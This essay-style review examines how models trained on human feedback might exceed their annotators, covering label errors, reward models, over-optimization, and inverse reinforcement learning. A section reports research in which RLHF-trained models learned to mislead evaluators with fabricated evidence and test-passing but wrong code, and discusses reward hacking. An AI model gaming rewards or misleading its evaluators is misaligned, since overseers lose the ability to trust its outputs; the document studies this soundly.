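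*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s. A model trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do better the more accurately it could predict where Mars would be. Training would therefore reward it for working out how planets move, even though Brahe never found the laws that govern their motion.

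The example works because Brahe recorded measurements, so the sky determined each new entry. If he had recorded his own forecasts, the best way to predict them would have been to reproduce his errors. Most annotations are closer to forecasts. Cunningham makes a similar point about the wording of prompts. A model that had learned more astronomy than its sources might still give the answer a human would give to "where will Venus be on June 16?", and use what it had learned only when completing the sentence "On June 16 Venus was observed to be".

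This is still mostly an argument about what is possible. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model outperforming people in this way. The page about Brahe itself mentions studies in which models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

### Real annotators share their errors

Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts made independent errors because the program drew each error at random. Real annotators have more in common and can make the same errors. In an example from *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, most people believe that Los Angeles is west of Reno, Nevada, when it is actually east. Asking more people would not correct the error.

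Annotators also read the same instructions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 language datasets for which crowd workers had written questions after seeing a few examples. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples and 59% of the workers' questions began with "What is the name" or something similar. Such patterns were much rarer when workers saw no examples. These patterns are shared habits rather than mistakes, but a misleading example could spread a mistake in the same way.

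Difficult items are another common cause of shared errors. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits labeling errors into parts that come from the item, the annotator and the circumstances. A second opinion can correct a careless slip, but it is less useful when the item itself misleads everyone. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) found this with people who marked objects in aerial and satellite images. A majority vote of independent annotators produced fewer false detections than having colleagues check one person's work, but it did not reduce missed objects, probably because everyone overlooks those that are in shadow or blend into their surroundings.

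*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measured how annotators' errors affect a model. The researchers paid crowd workers to label 50,000 tiny photographs whose correct classes were already known. One set had ten classes, such as "truck" and "deer", and three workers labeled each photograph. On average a worker was wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. If the workers had erred independently and picked wrong classes at random, the vote would have been wrong about 6% of the time.

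They then trained image classifiers on these labels and tested them on new photographs. For comparison, they simulated errors that confused the same classes equally often but fell on photographs at random.

| Training labels | Labels right | Standard training, real errors | Standard training, simulated errors | Divide-Mix, real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker, 10 classes | 82.8% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 95.2% |
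| Vote of three, 10 classes | 91.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 95.0% |
| One worker, 100 classes | 59.8% | 55.5% | 56.7% | 71.1% |

With ten classes and one worker's labels, a network trained the standard way was about two percentage points more accurate than the labels. The gap would have been eight points if the errors had fallen at random. Real errors cluster on ambiguous photographs, where the network can learn them as if they were a rule. In the other two rows, the network was less accurate than its labels. Label errors are only part of the reason, since even training on correct labels gave only 92.9% accuracy with ten classes and 76.7% with a hundred.

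Divide-Mix, a method designed for unreliable labels, did far better. It trains two networks and treats labels that are hard to fit as probable mistakes. With one worker's labels it reached 95.2%, compared with 91.0% for three workers voting. This goes beyond plain imitation, because the method uses the networks' own predictions about the photographs to select which labels to rely on.

Some errors are too common for imitation to correct easily. When workers chose among 100 classes, the label they most often gave to photographs of pine trees was wrong, and the same was true for shrews and streetcars. In these cases a misconception is more common than the truth, as when 40% of workers choose the same wrong label and 35% choose the right one. Some labels counted as errors were not the worker's fault, though. Wei and colleagues found photographs of a man holding a flatfish where the official label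 was "flatfish" and workers had written "man".

Errors can be even more alike when the annotators are language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option. The models' majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

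*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether language models favor correct answers even when wrong ones are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model gave it 59%, while smaller models did not favor it. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got no advantage at any of these sizes. The correct solution did get a slight advantage over a different false rule that corrupted only one step of each solution. This tendency is therefore weak protection against a mistake that many annotators make in the same way.

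Yet language models do not simply repeat popular beliefs. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports that people are more likely than the models to accept myths such as the claim that handwriting reveals personality. This may be because the web contains refutations as well as the myths, and people who write about psychology at length may often know better. But the result could also come from training done after the models learned to imitate web text, so it is not clear evidence of what imitation alone can do.

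Paid annotation may lose this advantage because annotators, unlike web authors, don't choose what to write about. Cunningham warns that fine-tuning on the work of non-expert raters could therefore make a model worse at using the specialist knowledge it picked up from the web. Companies that hire doctors to write about medicine and lawyers to write about law recover some of the advantage, but specialists who learned from the same textbooks can share mistakes too.

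## Why can judging answers teach a model more than writing them?

A model that imitates annotators can learn only the skills that appear somewhere in their answers. When annotators judge instead, the model writes the answers and the annotators only have to tell better ones from worse ones. Touvron and colleagues compare this to art, where people who paint badly can still appreciate and critique a painting. If people can recognize better answers than they can write, a model trained on their judgments could outperform them.

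### Choosing among a model's own answers

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question well 30% of the time. A judge compares two of its answers, and when only one is good, she picks it 80% of the time. Both answers are good in 9% of pairs and exactly one is good in 42%, so she picks a good answer about 43% of the time (9% + 0.8 × 42%).

She can repeat this as a knockout tournament, in which the winners of one round meet in the next. If a share p of the answers entering a round is good, and she picks the good answer from a mixed pair with probability q, the share of good answers among the winners is

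p + p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

| Answers in the knockout | Judge right 40% of the time | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 26% | 30% | 43% | 47% |
| 4 | 22% | 30% | 57% | 67% |
| 8 | 19% | 30% | 72% | 84% |

A judge who picks the better of two answers only half the time adds nothing, because that is no better than chance. One who is right only 40% of the time does harm, because she usually picks the worse answer.

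The formula does not include the judge's own writing ability. If she would write a good answer half the time, a perfect copy of her would score 50%, and a knockout among four answers from the weaker model would beat that. The calculation assumes that she is equally accurate in every round and that no particular kind of bad answer reliably fools her.

An accuracy of 80% is plausible for trained annotators. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If every comparison had a right answer and the annotators made mistakes independently, each would have been right about 84% of the time. Shared biases also produce agreement, so the true figure may be lower.

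### From comparisons to a reward model

Human judges cannot hold a tournament for every question that users ask, so developers train a reward model to take their place. Some developers now do this without human labels, but the standard method learns from comparisons. It uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that a person prefers A to B:

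P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

This is Jeon and colleagues' formula with two options and β set to 1. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1.39 points gives 80%. To train the reward model, developers minimize the average of

loss = −log P(chosen answer over rejected answer)

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the annotator's choice one point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores that choice one point below.

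A reward model can judge more consistently than the people it learned from. If annotators prefer clear poems to muddled ones 80% of the time, the reward model fits their choices best by scoring the clear poems 1.39 points higher. It then gives the clear poem the higher score every time, so the annotators' occasional slips cancel out, though biases that most of them share do not. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a similar benefit from pooling in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where taking the most common of three annotators' verdicts raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

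Only differences between a reward model's scores matter, so developers can put the zero anywhere. Stiennon and colleagues put it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their data, so a positive score means that a summary scored above that average.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise the average value of

r(x, y) − λ · log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that it gave before this stage began. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the starting point. Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.05, so making a summary ten times as likely cost about 0.12 points. If training worked perfectly, the result would be

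π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Suppose the model that answers well 30% of the time has good answers that score 1.39 points higher than its bad ones. Training would raise that 30% to 63% with λ at 1, and to 87% with λ at 0.5.

Under the same formula, this kind of training can make a model's occasional answers more common, but it can't produce an answer the starting model would never give. The probability of that answer starts at zero, and no score can raise it.

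### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

Stiennon and colleagues tested the method on Reddit posts that included the poster's own summary. They kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned language models to imitate those summaries. Annotators then made about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries, some written by humans and some by various models. The researchers coached the annotators closely and had them write down what each summary seemed to mean before they read the post.

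A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on these comparisons wrote summaries that annotators preferred to the posters' own 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that only imitated the posters. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries. After the researchers adjusted for length, annotators still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. Its summaries got full marks on a seven-point scale 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the posters'.

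Stiennon and colleagues ran every model at a temperature of zero, so the imitation models already had whatever benefit comes from canceling independent errors. One reason they give for the remaining gap is that imitation training does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones. It can penalize an unusual synonym as heavily as an invented fact, but an annotator comparing two summaries cares much more about the invented fact.

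These models outperformed Reddit posters, though, not their own annotators. The posters wrote for other Reddit users, before anyone had drawn up the criteria that the annotators applied. Human-written references can also be easy to outperform. In the researchers' tests on news articles, annotators preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary. In the 20 cases where that preference was strongest, 13 of the references left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

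The study also does not show that an hour of judging teaches a model more than an hour of writing. Annotators spent thousands of hours on the comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have them spend as long writing demonstrations.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) measured what comparisons add to a model that has already learned by imitation. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 example answers, then collected comparisons of its own answers to another 10,000 instructions. Training it against a reward model built from these comparisons raised its win rate against Davinci003, an OpenAI model, from 44% to 55%. The other training methods they tried did less well, including training the model to imitate the winning answer from each comparison.

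A judgment can also come as written advice. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote feedback on 100 summaries, a model used it to revise them, and the researchers fine-tuned a model on the best revisions. Evaluators preferred the fine-tuned model's summaries to human ones 51% of the time, roughly a tie, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries.

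### InstructGPT and Llama 2

Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from summaries to the full range of requests that users made to GPT-3. Annotators preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, annotators preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

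Annotators who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not merely learned its trainers' tastes. Ouyang and colleagues also split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the remaining group's choices 69.6% of the time, only slightly less often than the choices of the groups they were trained on (72.4%). The main tests show that training on annotators' comparisons improved InstructGPT. They don't show whether it outperformed its annotators, because they compared it with other models rather than with answers the annotators had written.

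In the Llama 2 report, Touvron and colleagues say they think annotators are more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them. In their account, the reward model quickly learned to give badly written answers low scores, and training then removed the worst answers first. They also argue that a model can produce answers that even the best annotators would not have written but can still judge. They suggest that this is why language models write better than people in some tasks.

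In 2023, Lambert called the Llama 2 paper the first to say that training on comparisons raises what a model can achieve, when other groups were describing such training as a tool for style or safety. The paper's direct evidence for this claim is limited. A chart shows scores rising across successive versions of Llama 2 as the low ones disappear, but those scores come from Meta's own reward model, and the training was meant to raise them.

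Meta's data suggest why the worst answers would be eliminated first. The helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 81% of the pairs in which they had called one answer "significantly better". Agreement fell to 68% for "better", 61% for "slightly better" and 55% when the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure. Annotators also agree with one another less when the answers are similar. In the knockout, the judge's accuracy would therefore drift from 80% toward 50% as the bad answers dropped out and she had to choose between answers of similar quality.

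To train Llama 2, Meta had its largest model write several answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best one, and fine-tuned on those picks. The first three versions used only this method, with the best answers drawn from the previous version's output. Selection can weaken a skill as well as strengthen it. For example, the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming lines. Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions.

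### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Suppose 30% of a model's answers are good, 68% are plainly bad, and 2% are wrong but so polished that the reward model scores them above the good ones. A developer has the model write several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is good | Chosen answer is polished but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
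| 4 | 71% | 8% |
| 8 | 81% | 15% |
| 16 | 72% | 28% |
| 64 | 27% | 73% |

The average score rises all the way down the table, but quality peaks at around eight answers. Choosing from a few answers removes the plainly bad ones, which are common, while choosing from many picks out the rare ones that score well because of the reward model's mistake. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an early reward model, with progressively weaker penalties for drifting from the starting model. Annotators liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to their preferences. Even the final reward model undervalued brevity, a flaw that training could exploit. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher only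 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

Mapping the whole curve with human judges would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the humans with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its judgments, optimized a language model against each proxy, and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

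They measured how far the language model had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from its starting point. The gold score followed simple curves, with constants a and b that differ between the two methods:

choosing the best of n answers: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/2b and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for choices among up to 60,000.

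Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. In these experiments, the penalty for drift worked much like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off between distance and quality.

If the curve is this regular, a developer can stop near the peak, and the practical question is how far a given number of comparisons can take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an answer. With M comparisons and a permitted divergence of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

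√min(log M, K)

Allowing more divergence than the data support only risks over-optimization, so K should grow in proportion to log M. More data bring sharply diminishing returns. By this formula, increasing the comparisons from a thousand to a million would raise the achievable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The law fitted well, even when random noise reversed a third of the verdicts. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

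Training without a separate reward model does not prevent over-optimization. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on the comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also describes how the model's performance rises and then falls under these methods. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that over-optimization can begin before these methods have gone through the data once.

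It is less clear whether more capable models over-optimize more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) collects conflicting results. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the language model made little difference. With direct methods, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimized less than a one-billion-parameter model. In other experiments, more capable agents often exploited flawed rewards, scoring higher on the flawed measure and lower on the true one.

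Meta addressed this problem by having annotators compare answers from the newest version of Llama 2 each week, because a reward model quickly becomes less accurate when the answers no longer resemble those it learned from. In the example with the polished answers, fresh comparisons would expose the reward model's mistake as soon as the model began to exploit it, if the annotators could see that the polished answers were wrong.

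### Answers that fool the annotators too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what happens when evaluators cannot easily tell whether an answer is correct. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training against a reward model built on human judgments.) In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could run it and write tests for it.

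The researchers trained models for the reading task against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded models for writing programs that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

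Training made evaluators approve more answers but barely increased the number that were correct. Evaluators also accepted many more of the wrong ones:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialized reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

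The trained models made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The original model's program passed 58% of the full set and was easier to recognize as wrong.

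Evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so carelessness does not explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the change.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute much of the study's evidence after examining its code, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected these problems and reran one of the experiments, they found no support for the original claims. They did not rerun the others, so those results have been neither reproduced nor refuted. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of their post reports that Wen defends the setup as realistic, though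 the commenter was not persuaded.

The percentages in the table are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches a model to mislead. But in a forum version of their reply, Chandna and colleagues agree it is clearly true that optimizing for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and they add that this has happened in practice. More training cannot remove that incentive when the annotators cannot tell which answer is right, because it is like running more rounds of the knockout with a judge who is right 40% of the time.

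### Giving the judge some help

Making the judge more accurate does address the problem. In the knockout among eight answers, raising her accuracy from 40% to 80% increases the share of good results from 19% to 72%, and raising it to 90% increases the share to 84%.

One way to do this is to have a model write a critique of each answer before the annotator judges it. Nobody can check a 5,000-token passage thoroughly in three minutes. But if a critique points out that a quotation does not appear in the passage, the annotator can confirm this in seconds by searching for it. A critique of a program might include an input that makes it fail, which the annotator can run. This applies the original premise again, since checking a criticism is often easier than thinking of it.

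In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues proposed training models to help people evaluate answers. Besides critiques, Wen and colleagues list three kinds of help that researchers have tried: breaking a task into smaller parts, generating test cases, and having models debate each other in front of a judge.

A critic model can invent a flaw in a correct answer, and if developers train it to win annotators' approval, it too can learn to be persuasive rather than right. Critiques are safest when annotators can check each criticism independently, as with a quotation or a failing input, and least useful when they are as hard to verify as the answer itself.

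A fair test would therefore use answers whose mistakes are hard to spot. Wen and colleagues note that Saunders and colleagues tested critiques this way in 2022, using subtle and misleading errors, but that most studies of assisted judging up to 2024 did not. Help that works on ordinary mistakes may work less well on answers that training has selected for getting past human judges.

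## Can a model infer what annotators were trying to do, and do it better?

A demonstration can reveal an annotator's aim even when she falls short of it. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer that aim by searching for a reward that would explain her behavior. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which searches for behavior that earns a given reward. The model then pursues the inferred reward, and if it can plan further ahead than the annotator or control a robot more precisely, it may achieve her aim better than she did.

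Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics to infer what people want from what they choose. The largest published real-world use they know of is in Google Maps. Researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips to capture how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality worldwide by 16–24%. That figure alone does not show that the routes were better than the ones travelers would have picked themselves.

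### Inferring a goal from noisy choices

Suppose a learner watches which way a cyclist rides to work. She uses two routes and has never noticed a third.

| Route | Minutes | Hills | Share of her rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 73% |
| B | 15 | 1 | 27% |
| C | 17 | 0 | 0% |

The usual way to explain such choices is the noisy-choice model, which is Jeon and colleagues' formula with Q in place of the immediate reward. In situation s, a person takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), where β is again her reliability. Q is the total reward she can expect from an action, now and later:

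Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the situation that follows)

Here r is the immediate reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A chess player who gives up her queen to force checkmate takes an action with a poor immediate reward but a high Q.

The cyclist makes only one choice per ride, so Q is simply the reward. Suppose the learner assumes that β is 1, that each minute costs her one point and that each hill costs her w points. The formula gives 73% for route A when its Q is one point higher than route B's:

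−20 − (−15 − w) = 1, so w = 6

A hill is therefore as bad for her as six extra minutes. That gives route A a penalty of 20 points, route B 21 and route C only 17. A perfect copy of the cyclist would divide its rides between A and B, and at a low sampling temperature it would always take A. The learner has a map, so it can recommend C.

### T-REX: learning from ranked attempts

For years, inverse reinforcement learning rarely provided this advantage. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the usual practice of finding a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal. When the demonstrations are poor, a model that optimizes such a reward performs poorly too. Their method, T-REX, instead learns a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others.

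They tested it on Atari video games such as Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. For each game they took 12 recordings of play and ranked them from worst to best, which requires at most 66 comparisons.

They then trained a network to look at four successive frames, with the score hidden, and output a reward. Training used the Bradley–Terry loss to push the summed rewards for the better recording above those for the worse one. Twelve recordings make few training examples, so for most games Brown and colleagues cut them into 6,000 pairs of clips. The clip from the better recording never started earlier than its partner, so the network did not have to compare a good player's opening moves with a bad player's later progress.

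In the last step, reinforcement learning trained a new player for 50 million frames on the learned reward alone.

This can lead to better play than the best recording because a ranking shows a direction of improvement. If three recordings clear 5, 10 and 20 bricks, a simple reward that fits their order rises with every brick cleared and is highest when all the bricks are gone. Brown and colleagues saw something similar in Space Invaders, where the learned reward was highest on a screen with every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had reached.

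In the main experiment, partly trained AI players produced the demonstrations, which were ranked by their true scores. In another version, six crowd workers watched each pair of recordings and voted for the better one.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Crowd's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
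| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when it used the true ranking and in five when it used the crowd's ranking. These results come from the best of three training runs, and the demonstrations were weak. The best Beam Rider demonstration scored 1,332, whereas an earlier study used one that scored 19,844.

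The Q*bert result is also less impressive than it looks. The learned reward tracked the true score poorly in that game, and the player succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had shown. Its success was due more to a lucky discovery than to correctly inferring what the demonstrators intended.

When trained on recordings of novice human players, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best of them in three of five games. In Video Pinball it scored 20,000, compared with the best player's 4,210. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge and Ms. Pac-Man, which, like Hero, involve finding a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

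Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible. From the worst set of demonstrations for a two-legged runner, T-REX learned to cover 47 units of distance, compared with 13 for the best demonstration in that set. A runner trained on the true reward, instead of the one T-REX inferred, covered 199. With a four-legged robot, T-REX covered 7 units, while the best demonstration covered 55.

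### Beating every demonstration on every measure

T-REX reduces everything to a single reward, which can leave out something the annotator cares about. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly, but the cart moved from side to side much more than in the demonstrations.

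An alternative is to look for behavior that is at least as good as the demonstrations on every measure, which doesn't require knowing how much weight the annotator gives each one. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) starts with a list of costs, such as time and jerkiness, and calls a model's behavior superhuman relative to a demonstration if none of its costs is higher than the demonstration's.

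Often no single behavior can achieve this against every demonstration, so they minimize the shortfall, which they call subdominance. For cost k it is

max(0, αₖ · [model's cost − demonstration's cost] + 1)

The weight αₖ sets how much a shortfall on that cost matters, and the learner adjusts it during training. The added 1 requires the model to beat the demonstration by a margin. One version of the method sums the results over all costs and averages them over the demonstrations.

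In the cyclist example, with both weights set to 1, route C has a subdominance of 1 against route A, because it is three minutes faster but only ties on hills. Its subdominance against route B is 3, because it is two minutes slower. Against a 40-minute ride over four hills, its subdominance would be 0, so adding that ride to the data would not change the choice of route. In the noisy-choice model, by contrast, a few very bad demonstrations can distort the inferred reward.

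Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to 300 targets. Each movement received penalties based on the cursor's distance from the target, its speed and its acceleration. The learned movements matched or beat 78% of new human movements on every penalty. Movements learned by inverse reinforcement learning with noisy choice did so for 50%, or at most 72% when the researchers first removed slow demonstrations from the training data.

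Shah and colleagues build on this with the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people facing a hard task often "satisfice", or settle for a result they find acceptable. A model that does at least as well as a demonstration on every cost should also be acceptable to the person who gave it, provided the list of costs covers what she cares about. Their method uses subdominance as the training signal for reinforcement learning, without first inferring a reward. The table shows the average score of the version that learns by practicing the task.

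| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 194 | 198 |
| Moon landing | 113 | 284 | 268 |
| Hopping robot | 858 | 3,441 | 1,470 |
| Running robot | 686 | 1,483 | 1,591 |
| Walking robot | 891 | 4,293 | 1,688 |
| Moon landing, human demonstrations | 173 | 303 | 193 |

The model beat the average demonstration every time, but it beat the best one only twice. The human demonstrations came from non-experts who steered the lander with a game controller. With these demonstrations, one of the five versions of the new method beat the human average by 20 points, but none came near the best human score. Of the other four versions, one scored 6 and three scored below zero, as did all the older methods, including T-REX. This is weak evidence that the method can learn from people.

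Shah and colleagues tested what happens as demonstrations get worse by removing the best 10% to 40% of the computer-generated ones. On the pole task, both their method and T-REX still outperformed the best remaining demonstration. On the other tasks, their method generally held up better than the alternatives, although T-REX did exceptionally well with the running robot.

The list of penalties can itself mislead the learner. In an example from Shah and colleagues, every step loses 10 points until the task succeeds. A person who succeeds after four steps loses 40 points. A model that fails and stops after three loses only 30, so it appears to do better than the person.

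### Telling goals from mistakes

The learner could recommend route C because it accounted for the cyclist's mistake. If it had assumed that she knew all three routes, it would have predicted that she would take C on 94% of her rides. Since she never takes it, the learner might have inferred that she strongly dislikes the streets on that route, and recommended route A.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this difficulty is fundamental. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The learner can predict her perfectly, but Christiano considers how to infer even roughly what she wants an open problem. A perfect model of her behavior only lets the learner mimic her. To do better than she does, it also needs a model of her mistakes, so that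 it can tell which parts of her behavior to discard.

Predicting a person's behavior more accurately does not provide a model of their errors, because the data show what the person did without marking which parts were mistakes. Christiano accepts that a simple model of error can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company.

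Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), prove that a learner cannot tell a person's goals from her errors by observing only her behavior. They describe a person as a reward plus a "planner", which turns the reward into behavior and contains all her biases. Many pairs of reward and planner produce exactly the same behavior.

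The noisy-choice formula shows why. It contains β and Q only as a product, and

(−β) · (−Q) = β · Q

Reversing both signs therefore leaves every probability unchanged. For the cyclist, reversing Q means that she enjoys long, hilly rides, so route A is worth 20 points to her and route B 21. Reversing β makes it −1, so she tends to pick the worse option. The probability that she takes route A is then

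exp(−20) / [exp(−20) + exp(−21)] = 73%

This is the same as before, but a learner that believed this account would send her on the longest, hilliest route it could find. The reversal also works for tasks with many steps, as long as Q counts the rewards from what she actually goes on to do.

More observations cannot determine which account is right, because both predict the same behavior in every situation. Two other accounts fit equally well. She might have no goals and follow fixed habits, or she might want to do exactly what she does at every moment. A learner that accepted this last account would copy everything she does, including her mistakes.

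When two theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails here, because reversing two signs barely lengthens a description. They argue that the two accounts in which people make no mistakes are probably simpler than the true one, which has to specify people's biases in detail.

No researcher would believe the account with the signs reversed, but subtler confusions are harder to rule out. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as chocolate. A learner that treats all mistakes as random noise would conclude that people with higher last digits want chocolate more.

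A milder ambiguity remains even when the learner knows exactly how people make mistakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a proof that behavior then determines the reward except for a bonus that depends on the situation. For instance, the cyclist could gain 10 points for reaching a bridge and lose them when she leaves it. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the roads stay the same, because the same routes are best under all these rewards.

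### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is to assume that β is positive, so that people choose better options more often than worse ones. Mindermann and Armstrong call such a premise a normative assumption, because observation alone cannot establish it. It rules out the reversed account, but the learner still treats every systematic error as a preference.

A good fit to the data doesn't show that the inferred reward is right, because the noisy-choice model can fit any behavior that gives every option some chance. Setting β to 1 and Q to the logarithm of how often the person picks each option reproduces her choices exactly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the reward inferred this way need not be her actual one.

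Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the assumed model of behavior can also lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Assuming that people choose noisily tolerates more kinds of error than assuming that they act perfectly, according to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that none of the three main models of behavior is robust to small changes in what the learner observes.

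Researchers have also modeled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with a person's preferences. Ziebart and colleagues point out that this work relies mainly on simple, controlled experiments. They consider it harder to model how people go wrong in a complex task than to imitate what people do.

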